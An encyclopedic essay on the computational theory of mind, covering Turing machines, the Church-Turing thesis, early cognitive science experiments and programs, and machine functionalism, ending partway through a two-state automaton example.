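# The Computational Theory of Mind

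## What does it mean to say that the mind computes?

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is a computing system. Its supporters, called computationalists, claim that at least the core mental processes, such as reasoning, decision-making and perception, are literally computations, just as a calculator's long division is. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists, took shape around this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the theory as still the field's main paradigm.

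Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, reasonably prefer to speak of computational theories in the plural. Some computationalists think of mental computation as the rule-governed manipulation of symbols, others as activation spreading through networks of simple units. They also disagree about how much of the mind computes, and about whether the states involved must represent anything. They all draw on a precise notion of computation that logicians worked out in the 1930s. Many objections to the theory rest on a looser notion, usually taken from desktop computers, so it helps to understand the precise one.

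### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem, such as the school methods for adding and dividing. Logicians also use the term "effective method", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If followed without error, it yields the result after a finite number of steps. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity. One example is the truth-table test in elementary logic, in which a person checks every combination of truth values for a formula's letters to find out whether the formula is always true. A person can do this by rote, although a formula with thirty letters has over a billion combinations.

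The last condition is vague, since nobody has said what counts as insight. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, removed the vagueness by analysing what a person does while calculating. The word "computer" then meant such a person. Turing observed that a computer can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, no one can tell without counting whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The number of different symbols must also be finite, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to distinguish. Turing argued that the computer's "states of mind" must be finite in number for the same reason. The person's next action depends only on the symbols in view and the present state of mind, and any complicated action breaks down into simple ones that change one symbol or shift attention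 a short way along the paper.

Turing then showed how a written note could replace the state of mind. Suppose the person computing does one step, writes a note explaining how to continue, and goes home. Whoever picks up the note can do the next step and leave a new note.

The device that came out of this analysis is the Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and a fixed table settles what happens next, given the current state and the scanned symbol. In mathematical notation the table is a function

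δ: Q × Γ → Q × Γ × {L, R}

where Q is the set of states and Γ the alphabet. For each pair of a state and a symbol, δ gives the next state, the symbol to write and a move of one square to the left or right. Nothing else about the tape or the machine's past makes any difference to the next step.

### Adding two and three

*Addition on Turing Machines* (2013) describes a machine that adds numbers using only four working states and seven rules. The numbers are written in unary notation, where a row of strokes stands for a number, so 11 is two and 111 is three. In this example, the input is 11+111, or two plus three.

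| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 | right | first |
| first | + | 1 | right | second |
| second | 1 | 1 | right | second |
| second | blank | blank | left | erase |
| erase | 1 | blank | left | return |
| return | 1 | 1 | left | return |
| return | blank | blank | right | halt |

The head starts on the leftmost stroke, in the state "first". In the full run below, round brackets mark the scanned square and □ marks a blank one.

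| Moves made | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | (1)1+111 |
| 1 | first | 1(1)+111 |
| 2 | first | 11(+)111 |
| 3 | second | 111(1)11 |
| 4 | second | 1111(1)1 |
| 5 | second | 11111(1) |
| 6 | second | 111111(□) |
| 7 | erase | 11111(1) |
| 8 | return | 1111(1) |
| 9 | return | 111(1)1 |
| 10 | return | 11(1)11 |
| 11 | return | 1(1)111 |
| 12 | return | (1)1111 |
| 13 | return | (□)11111 |
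| 14 | halt | (1)1111 |

Writing a stroke over the plus sign joins the two rows, and erasing the last stroke removes the extra one this creates. The same seven rules add any two whole numbers, however large.

No rule mentions numbers or addition. As *Addition on Turing Machines* stresses, the plus sign has no meaning for the machine and only separates one row of strokes from the other. If we replaced every stroke with a star and the plus sign with a comma, both in the table and on the tape, the machine would make the same fourteen moves. Philosophers call features such as a symbol's shape or its place in a string syntactic properties, because we can specify them without saying what the symbol means. The machine's behaviour depends only on syntactic properties, but it still adds correctly for anyone who reads a row of n strokes as the number n.

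In this example, "computing the sum" can refer to the function, which pairs inputs with outputs (here, two numbers with their total), or to the algorithm, which is the particular series of steps. Many algorithms compute the same function. Lecture slides from Korea University contain another unary adder, which passes over the plus sign, erases the last stroke, and replaces the plus sign with a stroke only on the way back. Differences in notation matter even more. One binary adder in *Addition on Turing Machines* takes 98 steps to add two and three, while another, which encodes the input more cleverly, takes six. Most computationalists want to know the mind's algorithms as well as its functions, since two people who give the same answer to every sum might still be computing differently.

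### Universal machines and the Church-Turing thesis

The adding machine can only add, but Turing's paper also describes a universal machine that can do the work of any other. It works from the other machine's table, written as a string of symbols. In Turing's code, a state becomes the letter D followed by a number of As, a symbol becomes D followed by a number of Cs, and L and R stand for the moves. The first row of the adder's table is DADCCDCCRDA, with a semicolon to divide it from the next row. Given a whole table in this form at the start of its tape, the universal machine consults the rows one after another and reproduces what the coded machine would do. The coded table is in effect a program. A personal computer is universal in roughly this sense, except that its memory eventually runs out.

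Even a universal machine cannot compute every function. Replacing each letter of a machine's coded table with a digit turns the table into a whole number, so all the machines can in principle be listed as machine 1, machine 2 and so on. One function gives 0 for a number n if machine n outputs 1 when given n, and gives 1 otherwise. This function differs from each machine n on the input n, so no Turing machine computes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of all functions on the whole numbers. Turing was working on a problem from the mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a general procedure to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed independently that there is none.

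That result shows only that no Turing machine can do it. To conclude that no procedure can do it, we need the Church-Turing thesis, which is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a human being could obtain by an effective method. Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. Church started from the lambda calculus, a quite different formalism in which one computes by repeated substitution, and it picks out exactly the same functions. So did every later attempt at an exact analysis. The logician Kurt Gödel thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and was persuaded only after seeing Turing's.

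The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate with pencil and paper. It does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, or the brain in particular, although writers on the mind have often drawn that conclusion. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) uses this point to argue that computationalists take it for granted that psychological processes are Turing-computable, when this is an open question. He is right that the computational theory of mind cannot be derived from the Church-Turing thesis, so the case for it has to come from the study of minds. But the theory may not need to assume that psychological processes are Turing-computable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a computationalist can leave open whether all physical computation is equivalent to a Turing machine's, and could even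 accept "hypercomputation", the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute.

### Digital and analog computation

Turing machines are digital, which means that they operate in discrete steps on strings of clearly distinguishable symbols. Analog computers operate on quantities that vary continuously. Before electronic digital computers, engineers used analog machines called differential analysers, mainly to solve differential equations. A much older example is geometry with ruler and compass, which operates on shapes that can differ from one another by arbitrarily small amounts, unlike the strings on a Turing machine's tape.

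The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind* distinguishes a second sense of "analog," in which a computation is analog if it exploits a resemblance between its states and what they represent. For example, a longer row of strokes can stand for a larger number. The unary adder is therefore digital in the first sense and arguably analog in the second. Disputes over whether the brain is analog go more smoothly when the parties say which sense they mean.

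Colombo and Piccinini use the term "generic computing" to cover all varieties of computation. A system computes in this sense if it performs mathematical operations on variables, discrete or continuous, so that the outputs stand in the appropriate relation to the inputs or to the system's internal states. For them, the computational theory of mind in its most general form is the claim that the mind computes in this sense. Someone who thinks that mental processes vary continuously can therefore be a computationalist, but cannot model the mind closely on Turing's machine.

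### Three descriptions of a walk to the sink

A thirsty woman walks past the refrigerator, where there is orange juice, and fills a glass at the sink. A friend would explain that she wanted water rather than juice and believed that the tap would supply it. Philosophers call this an intentional description. It identifies mental states by their representational content, that is, by what they are about, and has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. Her belief is about the tap, and it is true or false depending on whether water comes out.

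A neurophysiologist would instead say that cells in her brain responded to a change in the concentration of her blood, signals passed between neurons, and impulses travelled down her spinal cord to her leg muscles. A neurophysiological description refers to neurons, synapses and other properties of the brain and body, and it can be complete in its own terms without using the word "wanted".

A computational description would be a third account of the same walk. In a made-up and much simplified example, one process assigns a value to each available action, a second compares the values and selects the highest, and a third works out a route from the stored position of the target and passes a series of commands to the muscles. The description specifies states and the rules for getting from one to the next. It doesn't specify what the states consist of, so the same procedure could run in neurons,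 in silicon chips or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in pulleys and levers. The possibility of one kind of state occurring in physically different systems is called multiple realizability.

Most people accept the friend's explanation, and everyone accepts that there is a true neurophysiological one. The computationalist's distinctive claim is that some description of the third kind is also true of the woman, and that it explains something about her behaviour that a list of neural events would not make clear. Computationalists disagree about whether such a description must refer to the content of her thoughts, for instance by mentioning water.

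### The claim and its misreadings

According to the computational theory of mind, the mind is a computing system, and at least its core processes are computations. People often call this "the computer metaphor", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to both words. "Metaphor" is wrong because computationalists mean literally that the mind computes, just as someone who says that the heart is a pump means that it pumps. "Computer" is misleading because it suggests a programmable machine with a keyboard, and most computing systems are not like that.

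*Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey, 1998) gives the popular summary that the mind is, roughly, the software of the brain. This conveys that organisation matters more than material, but it also suggests that someone could load the brain with a different program. Most Turing machines, including the unary adder, can't be programmed in this way. Some early theorists wanted the stronger claim that the brain is programmable, because they hoped universality would explain the flexibility of human intelligence. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that the brain is not a programmable general-purpose computer, but their objection doesn't affect theorists who don't need the stronger claim.

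Turing's machine has other features that no one expects the mind to share. It performs one operation at a time, while many other formalisms allow many at once. In a cellular automaton, for example, all the cells of a large grid update their states simultaneously, and such automata can compute whatever Turing machines can. Turing's machine is also deterministic, but a computationalist can use rules that fix only the probability of each next state. Its tape is endless, whereas a psychological model will have a large but finite memory. The tape is also slow to search, because the machine's head has to pass over every square between two locations, so some computationalists credit the mind with a memory that, like a modern computer's, gives direct access to each location. Finally, a mind gets its inputs from eyes and ears and sends its outputs to muscles, so a full theory has to explain how computation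 connects with both. All these changes preserve the idea of states that succeed one another according to rules, which can be described without specifying what the system is made of.

**Modelling.** Meteorologists run computer models of storms, but the computing happens in their machines, not in the storm. Rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems can also be modelled computationally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly insists that nothing follows about whether they compute. A psychologist could likewise use a computer model of memory to make predictions while rejecting the computational theory of mind or remaining neutral on it. The theory is true only if the steps of the computation take place in the person and produce the person's behaviour. The mere existence of good computational models of the mind is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. To support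 the theory, a model has to get the intermediate steps right, and there has to be a principled difference between systems that compute and systems that can merely be modelled computationally. Whether there is such a difference is a question about physical systems in general.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Pain, for instance, is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing and a wish for relief. Block and Rey class the computational theory of mind as the most influential form of functionalism, and many philosophers have used the two names almost interchangeably. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) argues that this is a confusion and that neither doctrine entails the other.

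Computationalism is a view about what kind of process thinking is, while functionalism is a view about what it is to be in a mental state, and a person can hold either without the other. An example that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used in the 1960s shows that a functional definition need not involve computation. A valve lifter in a car engine is whatever lifts the valves that let in the fuel, whether that is a camshaft or some other part. One could likewise define pain by its causal role and add that the role is not computational. Other people hold that thinking is computation without holding that causal role is what makes a belief the belief it is. They may say, for example, that a belief about water depends partly on its connection with actual water outside the head.

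Piccinini traces the confusion between functionalism and computationalism to two assumptions in the writings of Fodor and Hilary Putnam. One was that any functional analysis in psychology is already a computational description. The other was that everything can be described as computing, which would make anything functional computational too. Putnam's theory of mental states as states of an abstract machine did combine the two doctrines, but his first statement of functionalism, as Piccinini reads it, left open whether the mind's organisation was computational at all. Fodor came to regret the failure to keep the doctrines apart, and cited his own 1968 article as an example. Piccinini seems right to separate them, since an engine can be analysed functionally without computing anything. The combined view remains popular, and its name, computational functionalism, is best kept for the thesis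 that the right computational organisation is enough for having a mind.

**Physicalism.** Physicalists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. One can accept that and deny that the mind computes. Digestion is a physical process, but hardly anyone thinks it is a computation, and perhaps thinking is similar in this respect. Computationalism doesn't entail physicalism either. A computational description doesn't specify what the states are made of, so by itself it doesn't rule out that they occur in something non-physical. Computationalists are nearly always physicalists for other reasons, and the theory appeals to them partly because it shows how a physical thing could reason. A related worry is that if Turing machines are mathematical objects, outside space and time, a computing mind would have to be one as well. Colombo and Piccinini answer that a laptop computes the functions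 that an abstract formalism defines, yet is a physical object.

### Is computation information processing?

Cognitive scientists often explain "the mind computes" as "the mind processes information". Colombo calls the second phrase too generic to settle what the theory commits anyone to. "Information" has at least three meanings, and none of them makes the phrase a definition of computing.

The American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon introduced the best-known notion of information in 1948. Information in Shannon's sense is the reduction of uncertainty. A signal that singles out an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a choice among eight equally likely messages carries three. The meaning of the messages does not affect the measure. An old tape recorder that stores messages from a radio and plays them back processes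 information in a plain sense, and one can measure the Shannon information on the tape. But neither the Turing machine nor any other computational formalism helps much to explain how the recorder works. At most, the recorder implements a trivial model, such as an automaton with a single state.

One can resist the example by looking for a stricter notion of "processing" that the recorder fails to meet, but then that notion, not Shannon's theory, determines what counts as computing. Or one can accept that the recorder computes, as Piccinini and the philosopher Andrea Scarantino do, using a very broad notion of computation. That is consistent, but it makes "the mind computes" a less interesting claim, because people who propose the theory usually mean that minds have something in common with calculators but not with tape recorders.

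In its second meaning, information is reliable correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the number of rings goes with the number of years, and a rash can carry information about a disease. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a systematic theory on this idea. The counterexample is a household thermostat with a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms and straightens as it cools, which switches the heating off or on. The state of the strip correlates reliably with the temperature, and the device uses that correlation, but one wouldn't ordinarily say that it computes anything. A defender can reply that it computes a very simple function from temperatures to "on" and "off", but then faces the same choice as with the recorder.

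The third meaning is the everyday one, in which a sentence carries information because it says something true or false about the world. This is representational content again. Processing it isn't sufficient for computing, because the tape recorder stores and replays meaningful speech without computing. Philosophers dispute whether it is necessary. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and those who agree with him hold that a physical system computes only if its states stand for something. David Chalmers and Piccinini disagree, arguing that a Turing machine could shuffle symbols nobody has ever interpreted and still be computing. The unary adder gives their view some support, since its table contains no reference to numbers and its moves would be the same if the strokes meant nothing. Fodor's side can reply that without the numbers there would be no reason to call those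 moves addition.

If computation requires representation, then, as Colombo points out, the computational theory of mind can be true only if there are mental representations, and anyone who doubts that they exist has to reject it. If computation does not require representation, one could show that the mind computes without learning anything about how its states come to be about water, taps or anything else.

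## How did the theory come to dominate cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s?

The idea that thinking is a kind of calculation is about three hundred years older than the electronic computer. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in the 1650s that to reason is to reckon, meaning to add and subtract ideas. In his example, a man sees something in the distance and has only the idea of a body. As he gets closer, he sees it move by itself and then hears it speak sensibly, so he adds the ideas "living" and "rational" to "body" and arrives at the idea of a human being. Colombo also credits Hobbes with speculating that a suitably organised physical mechanism could carry out such operations. Hobbes could not say in any detail how the mechanism would work, but this became easier after Turing and Church defined computation precisely.

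### Neurons as logic gates

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts proposed that the brain itself is such a mechanism. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't, much as a statement is either true or false. The notation of logic can therefore describe a net of neurons.

They simplified a good deal to make this work. In their nets, a neuron fires when impulses arrive together at a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, the junctions through which other neurons stimulate it. A single impulse at an inhibitory synapse stops it from firing. Every synapse delays the signal by the same amount, so time passes in equal steps, and the wiring never changes.

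Suppose that neuron 3 needs two impulses to fire, and that neurons 1 and 2 each have one excitatory synapse on it. If Nᵢ(t) means that neuron i fires at step t, then

N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1) and N₂(t − 1)

| Neuron 1 at t − 1 | Neuron 2 at t − 1 | Impulses reaching neuron 3 | Neuron 3 at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | 2 | fires |
| fires | silent | 1 | silent |
| silent | fires | 1 | silent |
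| silent | silent | 0 | silent |

This is the truth table for "and", so neuron 3 works as an AND gate. If one impulse is enough to fire it, the same wiring gives "or". If one impulse is enough but neuron 2's synapse is inhibitory, neuron 3 fires when neuron 1 has fired and neuron 2 has not. McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such units can compute any logical combination of inputs that is false when all the inputs are silent.

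McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, but longer contact feels cold. In their net, the "cold" neuron fires only if the skin's cold receptor has fired at two successive steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor has fired and then fallen silent. Their formula also implies a flash of heat at the end of a longer contact, which they don't mention. They added that a net with a tape, and the means to scan it and act on it, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine.

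The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls McCulloch and Pitts's work probably the first digital model of the mind. They had shown that very simple parts, a little like neurons, could do logic, but not that real neurons do it. They knew that learning changes the brain's wiring. They argued that one can always find a fixed net that behaves like a changing one, but they denied that this equivalence explains how learning happens.

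### The case against behaviourism

Behaviourism dominated North American psychology through the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), so most American psychologists would have had little use for a theory of what goes on between stimulus and response. Behaviourists such as John B. Watson held that psychologists should study only the relations between observable stimuli and observable responses. They wanted data that anyone could check, and nobody can check another person's introspections. A strict behaviourist could explain a rat's left turn by the food that had followed earlier left turns, but not by saying that the rat remembered the layout of the maze.

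In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to a fact that is awkward to describe in those terms. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but what counts as an item depends on how they encode it. Most people cannot remember a string of eighteen binary digits. Someone who has learned to read them in threes, so that 101 becomes 5 and 111 becomes 7, has only six digits to remember and can convert them back afterwards. Miller called the recoded items chunks. Both people receive the same stimulus, so the difference in their performance must come from something they do with it internally.

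The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the behaviourist account of language. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the day, had suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. In a 1959 review, Chomsky pointed out that the viewer might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner could name the property responsible only after hearing the remark, so his theory predicted nothing. Chomsky also stressed that people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, which is hard to explain if language is a set of learned habits. He proposed instead that people have a mental grammar, a finite set of rules that covers an unlimited number of sentences, much as the adding machine's seven rules cover sums of any size.

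The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon complained instead that behaviourists had never tried to show that their mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they made the same charge against Gestalt psychology, which explained perception and problem solving by the mind's tendency to organise things into wholes. They thought both theories were so vague that one could easily reinterpret them as information-processing theories.

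Computers also weakened the behaviourists' main reason for avoiding inner states. A program has inner states that affect what it does, and they are not private or mysterious, since anyone can inspect the program and its memory. A psychologist could now propose a mental process, write it as a program, and test whether it produced the behaviour it was meant to explain.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

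In 1956, Newell and Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, created the Logic Theorist, a program for mathematical reasoning. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, where Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Because trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, the program worked backwards from the theorem, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would imply it, and used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide what to try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and one of its proofs was simpler than the one in the book.

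That was impressive evidence that a machine following formal rules could do work that people regard as requiring intelligence, but it was little evidence that people prove theorems in the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon took up that question with their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose main method they called means-ends analysis. GPS compared the present situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation couldn't yet be applied, making it applicable became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start without a new battery. Getting a battery becomes the new goal, so he thinks of a repair shop, and then of how to contact one.

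To test GPS as a theory of human thinking, Newell and Simon asked people to talk aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts, known as protocols, with the program's record of its goals and steps. This was the right kind of test because the protocols gave some evidence about people's intermediate steps as well as their answers. But Newell and Simon reported that they had derived many of GPS's basic mechanisms from protocols. Agreement with those protocols is therefore weak support for the theory, and agreement with protocols from new people and new problems counts for more. Protocols also include only what people notice and can put into words at the speed of speech.

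### Two reaction-time experiments

Psychologists could study faster processes by measuring how long people take to respond. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, the psychologist Sternberg (1966) showed eight students a series of one to six digits, with each digit displayed for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. Each student did 144 test trials, and the students made mistakes on only 1.3 per cent of the trials.

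The average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of digits, s, in the series:

response time ≈ 397 + 38s milliseconds

Responses took about 435 milliseconds when the series had one digit, and about 38 milliseconds longer for each further digit. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of digits in mind for many trials, and the increase per digit was nearly the same. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at 25 to 30 per second. The other 397 milliseconds of the one-digit time are for everything that doesn't depend on the length of the series, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the lever.

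He also inferred that the search does not stop when it finds a match. If it did, a person would make on average only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on "yes" trials, or 3.5 for a series of six, against six comparisons on "no" trials. The line for "yes" answers would then rise half as steeply as the line for "no" answers, but for series of two or more digits the slopes were practically equal. Sternberg pointed out that scanning the whole list and checking once at the end may still be quicker if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan. The scan ran about four times as fast as people can silently say the names of digits, so it could not be the inner rehearsal that the students reported. Sternberg had apparently timed the steps of a mental procedure that nobody could observe by introspection, and the procedure closely resembled a short computer program.

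Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, of Stanford University, used the same approach to study mental images. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), they showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each and asked whether the two objects in each pair had the same shape. Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face to form an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. In the other half, they were mirror images, so no rotation could make them match.

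For pairs with the same shape, the time again increased linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The subjects said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and the average slope corresponded to a rate of about 60° per second. Half the rotations were in the plane of the page, like turning a photograph on a table. The other half were in depth, which changes the flat drawing in a much more complicated way, but they took no longer. This suggests that people were working with something like a representation of the solid object rather than the lines on the page.

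Behaviourists had no obvious explanation for either experiment. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mental rotation findings also raised difficulties, though perhaps not insurmountable ones, for the digital model at the heart of the new field, because they seemed to give analog representations an important role in thinking. If an image really turns through all the intermediate angles, it changes continuously, while the contents of a Turing machine's tape change in discrete steps.

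### Different models, same reaction times

Sternberg knew that a straight line does not by itself prove that the comparisons happen one at a time. They might all start together and run independently, with the person responding when the slowest has finished. If their durations vary at random, more comparisons mean a longer wait on average, because at least one is more likely to be slow. Each additional comparison adds less to the wait than the one before, however, so the curve flattens out. Sternberg calculated the steepest increase that such a process could produce, and his data rose more steeply.

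His calculation doesn't apply if the comparisons share a limited capacity. Suppose that a single comparison takes 38 milliseconds when it has the mind's full capacity. Three simultaneous comparisons, with a third of the capacity each, will take three times as long, or 114 milliseconds, which is the same time that three successive comparisons would take. Several psychologists noticed this around 1970, as Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Some of their models were unrealistic because they gave every comparison a fixed duration, but others produced the same straight line with durations that vary at random. Straight lines mainly show that capacity is limited, but Townsend complained that his colleagues were still treating them as proof of serial processing twenty years later.

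Townsend thought the question could be answered. One test is to find two changes to a task that each slow down a different part of the process. If one change adds 50 milliseconds and the other adds 30, two parts that run in succession will take 80 milliseconds longer when both changes are present. If the parts run at the same time and the person waits for both, the delays overlap and the total increase is less than 80 milliseconds. Such tests also require assumptions, especially that each change affects only one part, so Townsend recommended combining several methods.

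The psychologist John Anderson defended a more pessimistic conclusion about mental images. Some researchers thought that the mind stores images in a picture-like format. Others thought that it stores both scenes and sentences as propositions, which are abstract descriptions that can be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) pointed out that a propositional model can easily reproduce the rotation results. The model describes an object's parts and orientation, and changes the recorded orientation in small steps, so larger rotations take longer. Supporters of images objected that the small steps are arbitrary, since such a model could turn something by 180° just by swapping left and right. Anderson replied that small steps are equally arbitrary in a picture model, because a computer simulation that stores an image as a set of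 points needs no more processing to turn it by 180° in one step than by 1°.

He then gave a general argument. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T the process that transforms the representation, and D the process that turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a different format, and let f translate every representation from the old format into the new one without losing any distinctions, so that f⁻¹ can translate it back. A model in the new format can use these processes:

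E\* = f E,  T\* = f T f⁻¹,  D\* = D f⁻¹

In D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) the translations cancel each other, leaving D(T(E(S))), the original response. The two models therefore behave alike in any experiment. Anderson concluded that psychologists can test a representation only together with the processes that use it. He accepted that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, but thought that only physiological data could settle whether a representation is pictorial or propositional.

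In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), a reply for the RAND Corporation, Frederick Hayes-Roth argued that the theorem does not support these conclusions. At least one good reason to agree is that translation takes time. The algebra guarantees the same responses but not the same delays, and the experiments had measured delays. To match the delays too, Anderson has to assume that T\* takes exactly as long as T, which would be a strange coincidence for some pairs of formats. Anderson's point about testing representations and processes together still seems right.

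These disputes weakened the computational theory of mind less than one might expect, because nearly all the competing models were computational. Serial and parallel searches are both algorithms, and the most explicit picture theory of the 1970s was a computer simulation. The experiments gave psychologists good reason to believe in internal processes that take measurable time and have limited capacity, but much weaker reason to believe in any particular algorithm.

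### Physical symbol systems and "the only game in town"

By the mid-1970s the theory's supporters were confident enough to state it as a general law, as Newell and Simon did in a lecture published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that has symbols (physical patterns), expressions (structures made of symbols), and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

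Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, by which they meant behaviour with about the scope of human intelligence. They claimed that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to have general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors knew what kind of cause to look for long before they knew the details.

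As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, Newell and Simon cited twenty years of AI programs, including chess programs that by then could compete with serious amateurs. As evidence that symbol systems are necessary, they cited the success of symbol-processing models in explaining how people solve problems, form concepts and remember. The evidence for necessity was weaker, because even a perfect symbolic model of human thought would show only that one intelligent species is a symbol system, and couldn't rule out intelligence of another kind. Their remaining evidence was that nobody had proposed a specific competing hypothesis.

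Fodor made this last consideration into a philosophical argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). In their best theories, psychologists assumed that a person making a considered choice represents the available actions, works out the likely consequences of each, and ranks them by preference. They assumed that a perceiver uses incomplete sensory evidence to test hypotheses about what is out there, and that a listener recovers a sentence's grammatical structure and meaning from a stream of sound. All these processes systematically derive some representations from others, and Fodor took that to be computation. He argued that no other theories seemed even remotely plausible, and that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. He concluded that we should accept both that the mind computes and that it has a language of thought, the system of mental symbols he believed such computation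 requires.

This became known as the "only game in town" argument. It is a good reason to work on a theory and some reason to believe it, since scientists generally accept the best explanation they have. But the best available explanation can still be false, particularly in a young science where people have had little time to think of alternatives. The argument also loses force as soon as a serious competitor appears. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor himself later came to think that only peripheral processes, mostly perceptual ones, are computational, and that nobody has any real explanation of central reasoning, in which almost any belief can turn out to be relevant.

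### The theory's standing since the 1980s

In the 1980s, connectionists revived the study of neural networks and questioned whether the mind needs symbols, although most of them still thought of mental processes as computations. Other researchers challenged the computational theory of mind more radically and tried to explain the mind through the living body and its continuous interaction with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed this view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and some of its supporters reject the computational theory altogether. Still other critics preferred to describe thinking with differential equations, as physicists describe a pendulum, rather than with representations or algorithms.

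In June 2026 Colombo judged that the computational theory of mind was still the main paradigm in cognitive science, though also one of the most contentious approaches. He says it has support because computational models are useful in psychology and neuroscience, and because artificial systems have succeeded at some kinds of learning, reasoning and language processing. But the theory is now much broader than the one Newell, Simon and Fodor defended in the 1970s. It includes neural networks as well as symbol systems, and much recent work combines ideas from both with evidence about the brain.

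## Could a mental state be a state of an abstract machine?

Psychologists wrote programs to explain mental processes like remembering and problem solving without having to settle what it is to be in a mental state, such as pain or the belief that it will rain. In the 1960s Putnam proposed that being in a mental state is being in a certain state of an abstract machine. Philosophers call this view machine functionalism. A machine with only two states is enough to explain the main idea.

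### A machine with two states

*What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) describes a finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving from one to the next, given an input. The automaton receives a series of 1s and, after each 1, outputs "Odd" or "Even" depending on how many it has received so far.

| Present state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
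| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |

The machine starts in S1, so three 1s in a row produce "Odd", "Even" and "Odd". The input is the same every time, so the output changes only because the state has changed.

S1 is the state in which a 1 leads to the output "Odd" and then to S2, while S2 is the state in which a 1 leads to "Even" and back to S1. These definitions look circular, because each mentions the other state. Block avoids the circle by defining the two states together. A machine x is in S1 if and only if

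∃P ∃Q [(if x is in P and gets a 1, x outputs "Odd" and goes into Q) and (if x is in Q and gets a 1, x outputs "Even" and goes into P) and x is in P]

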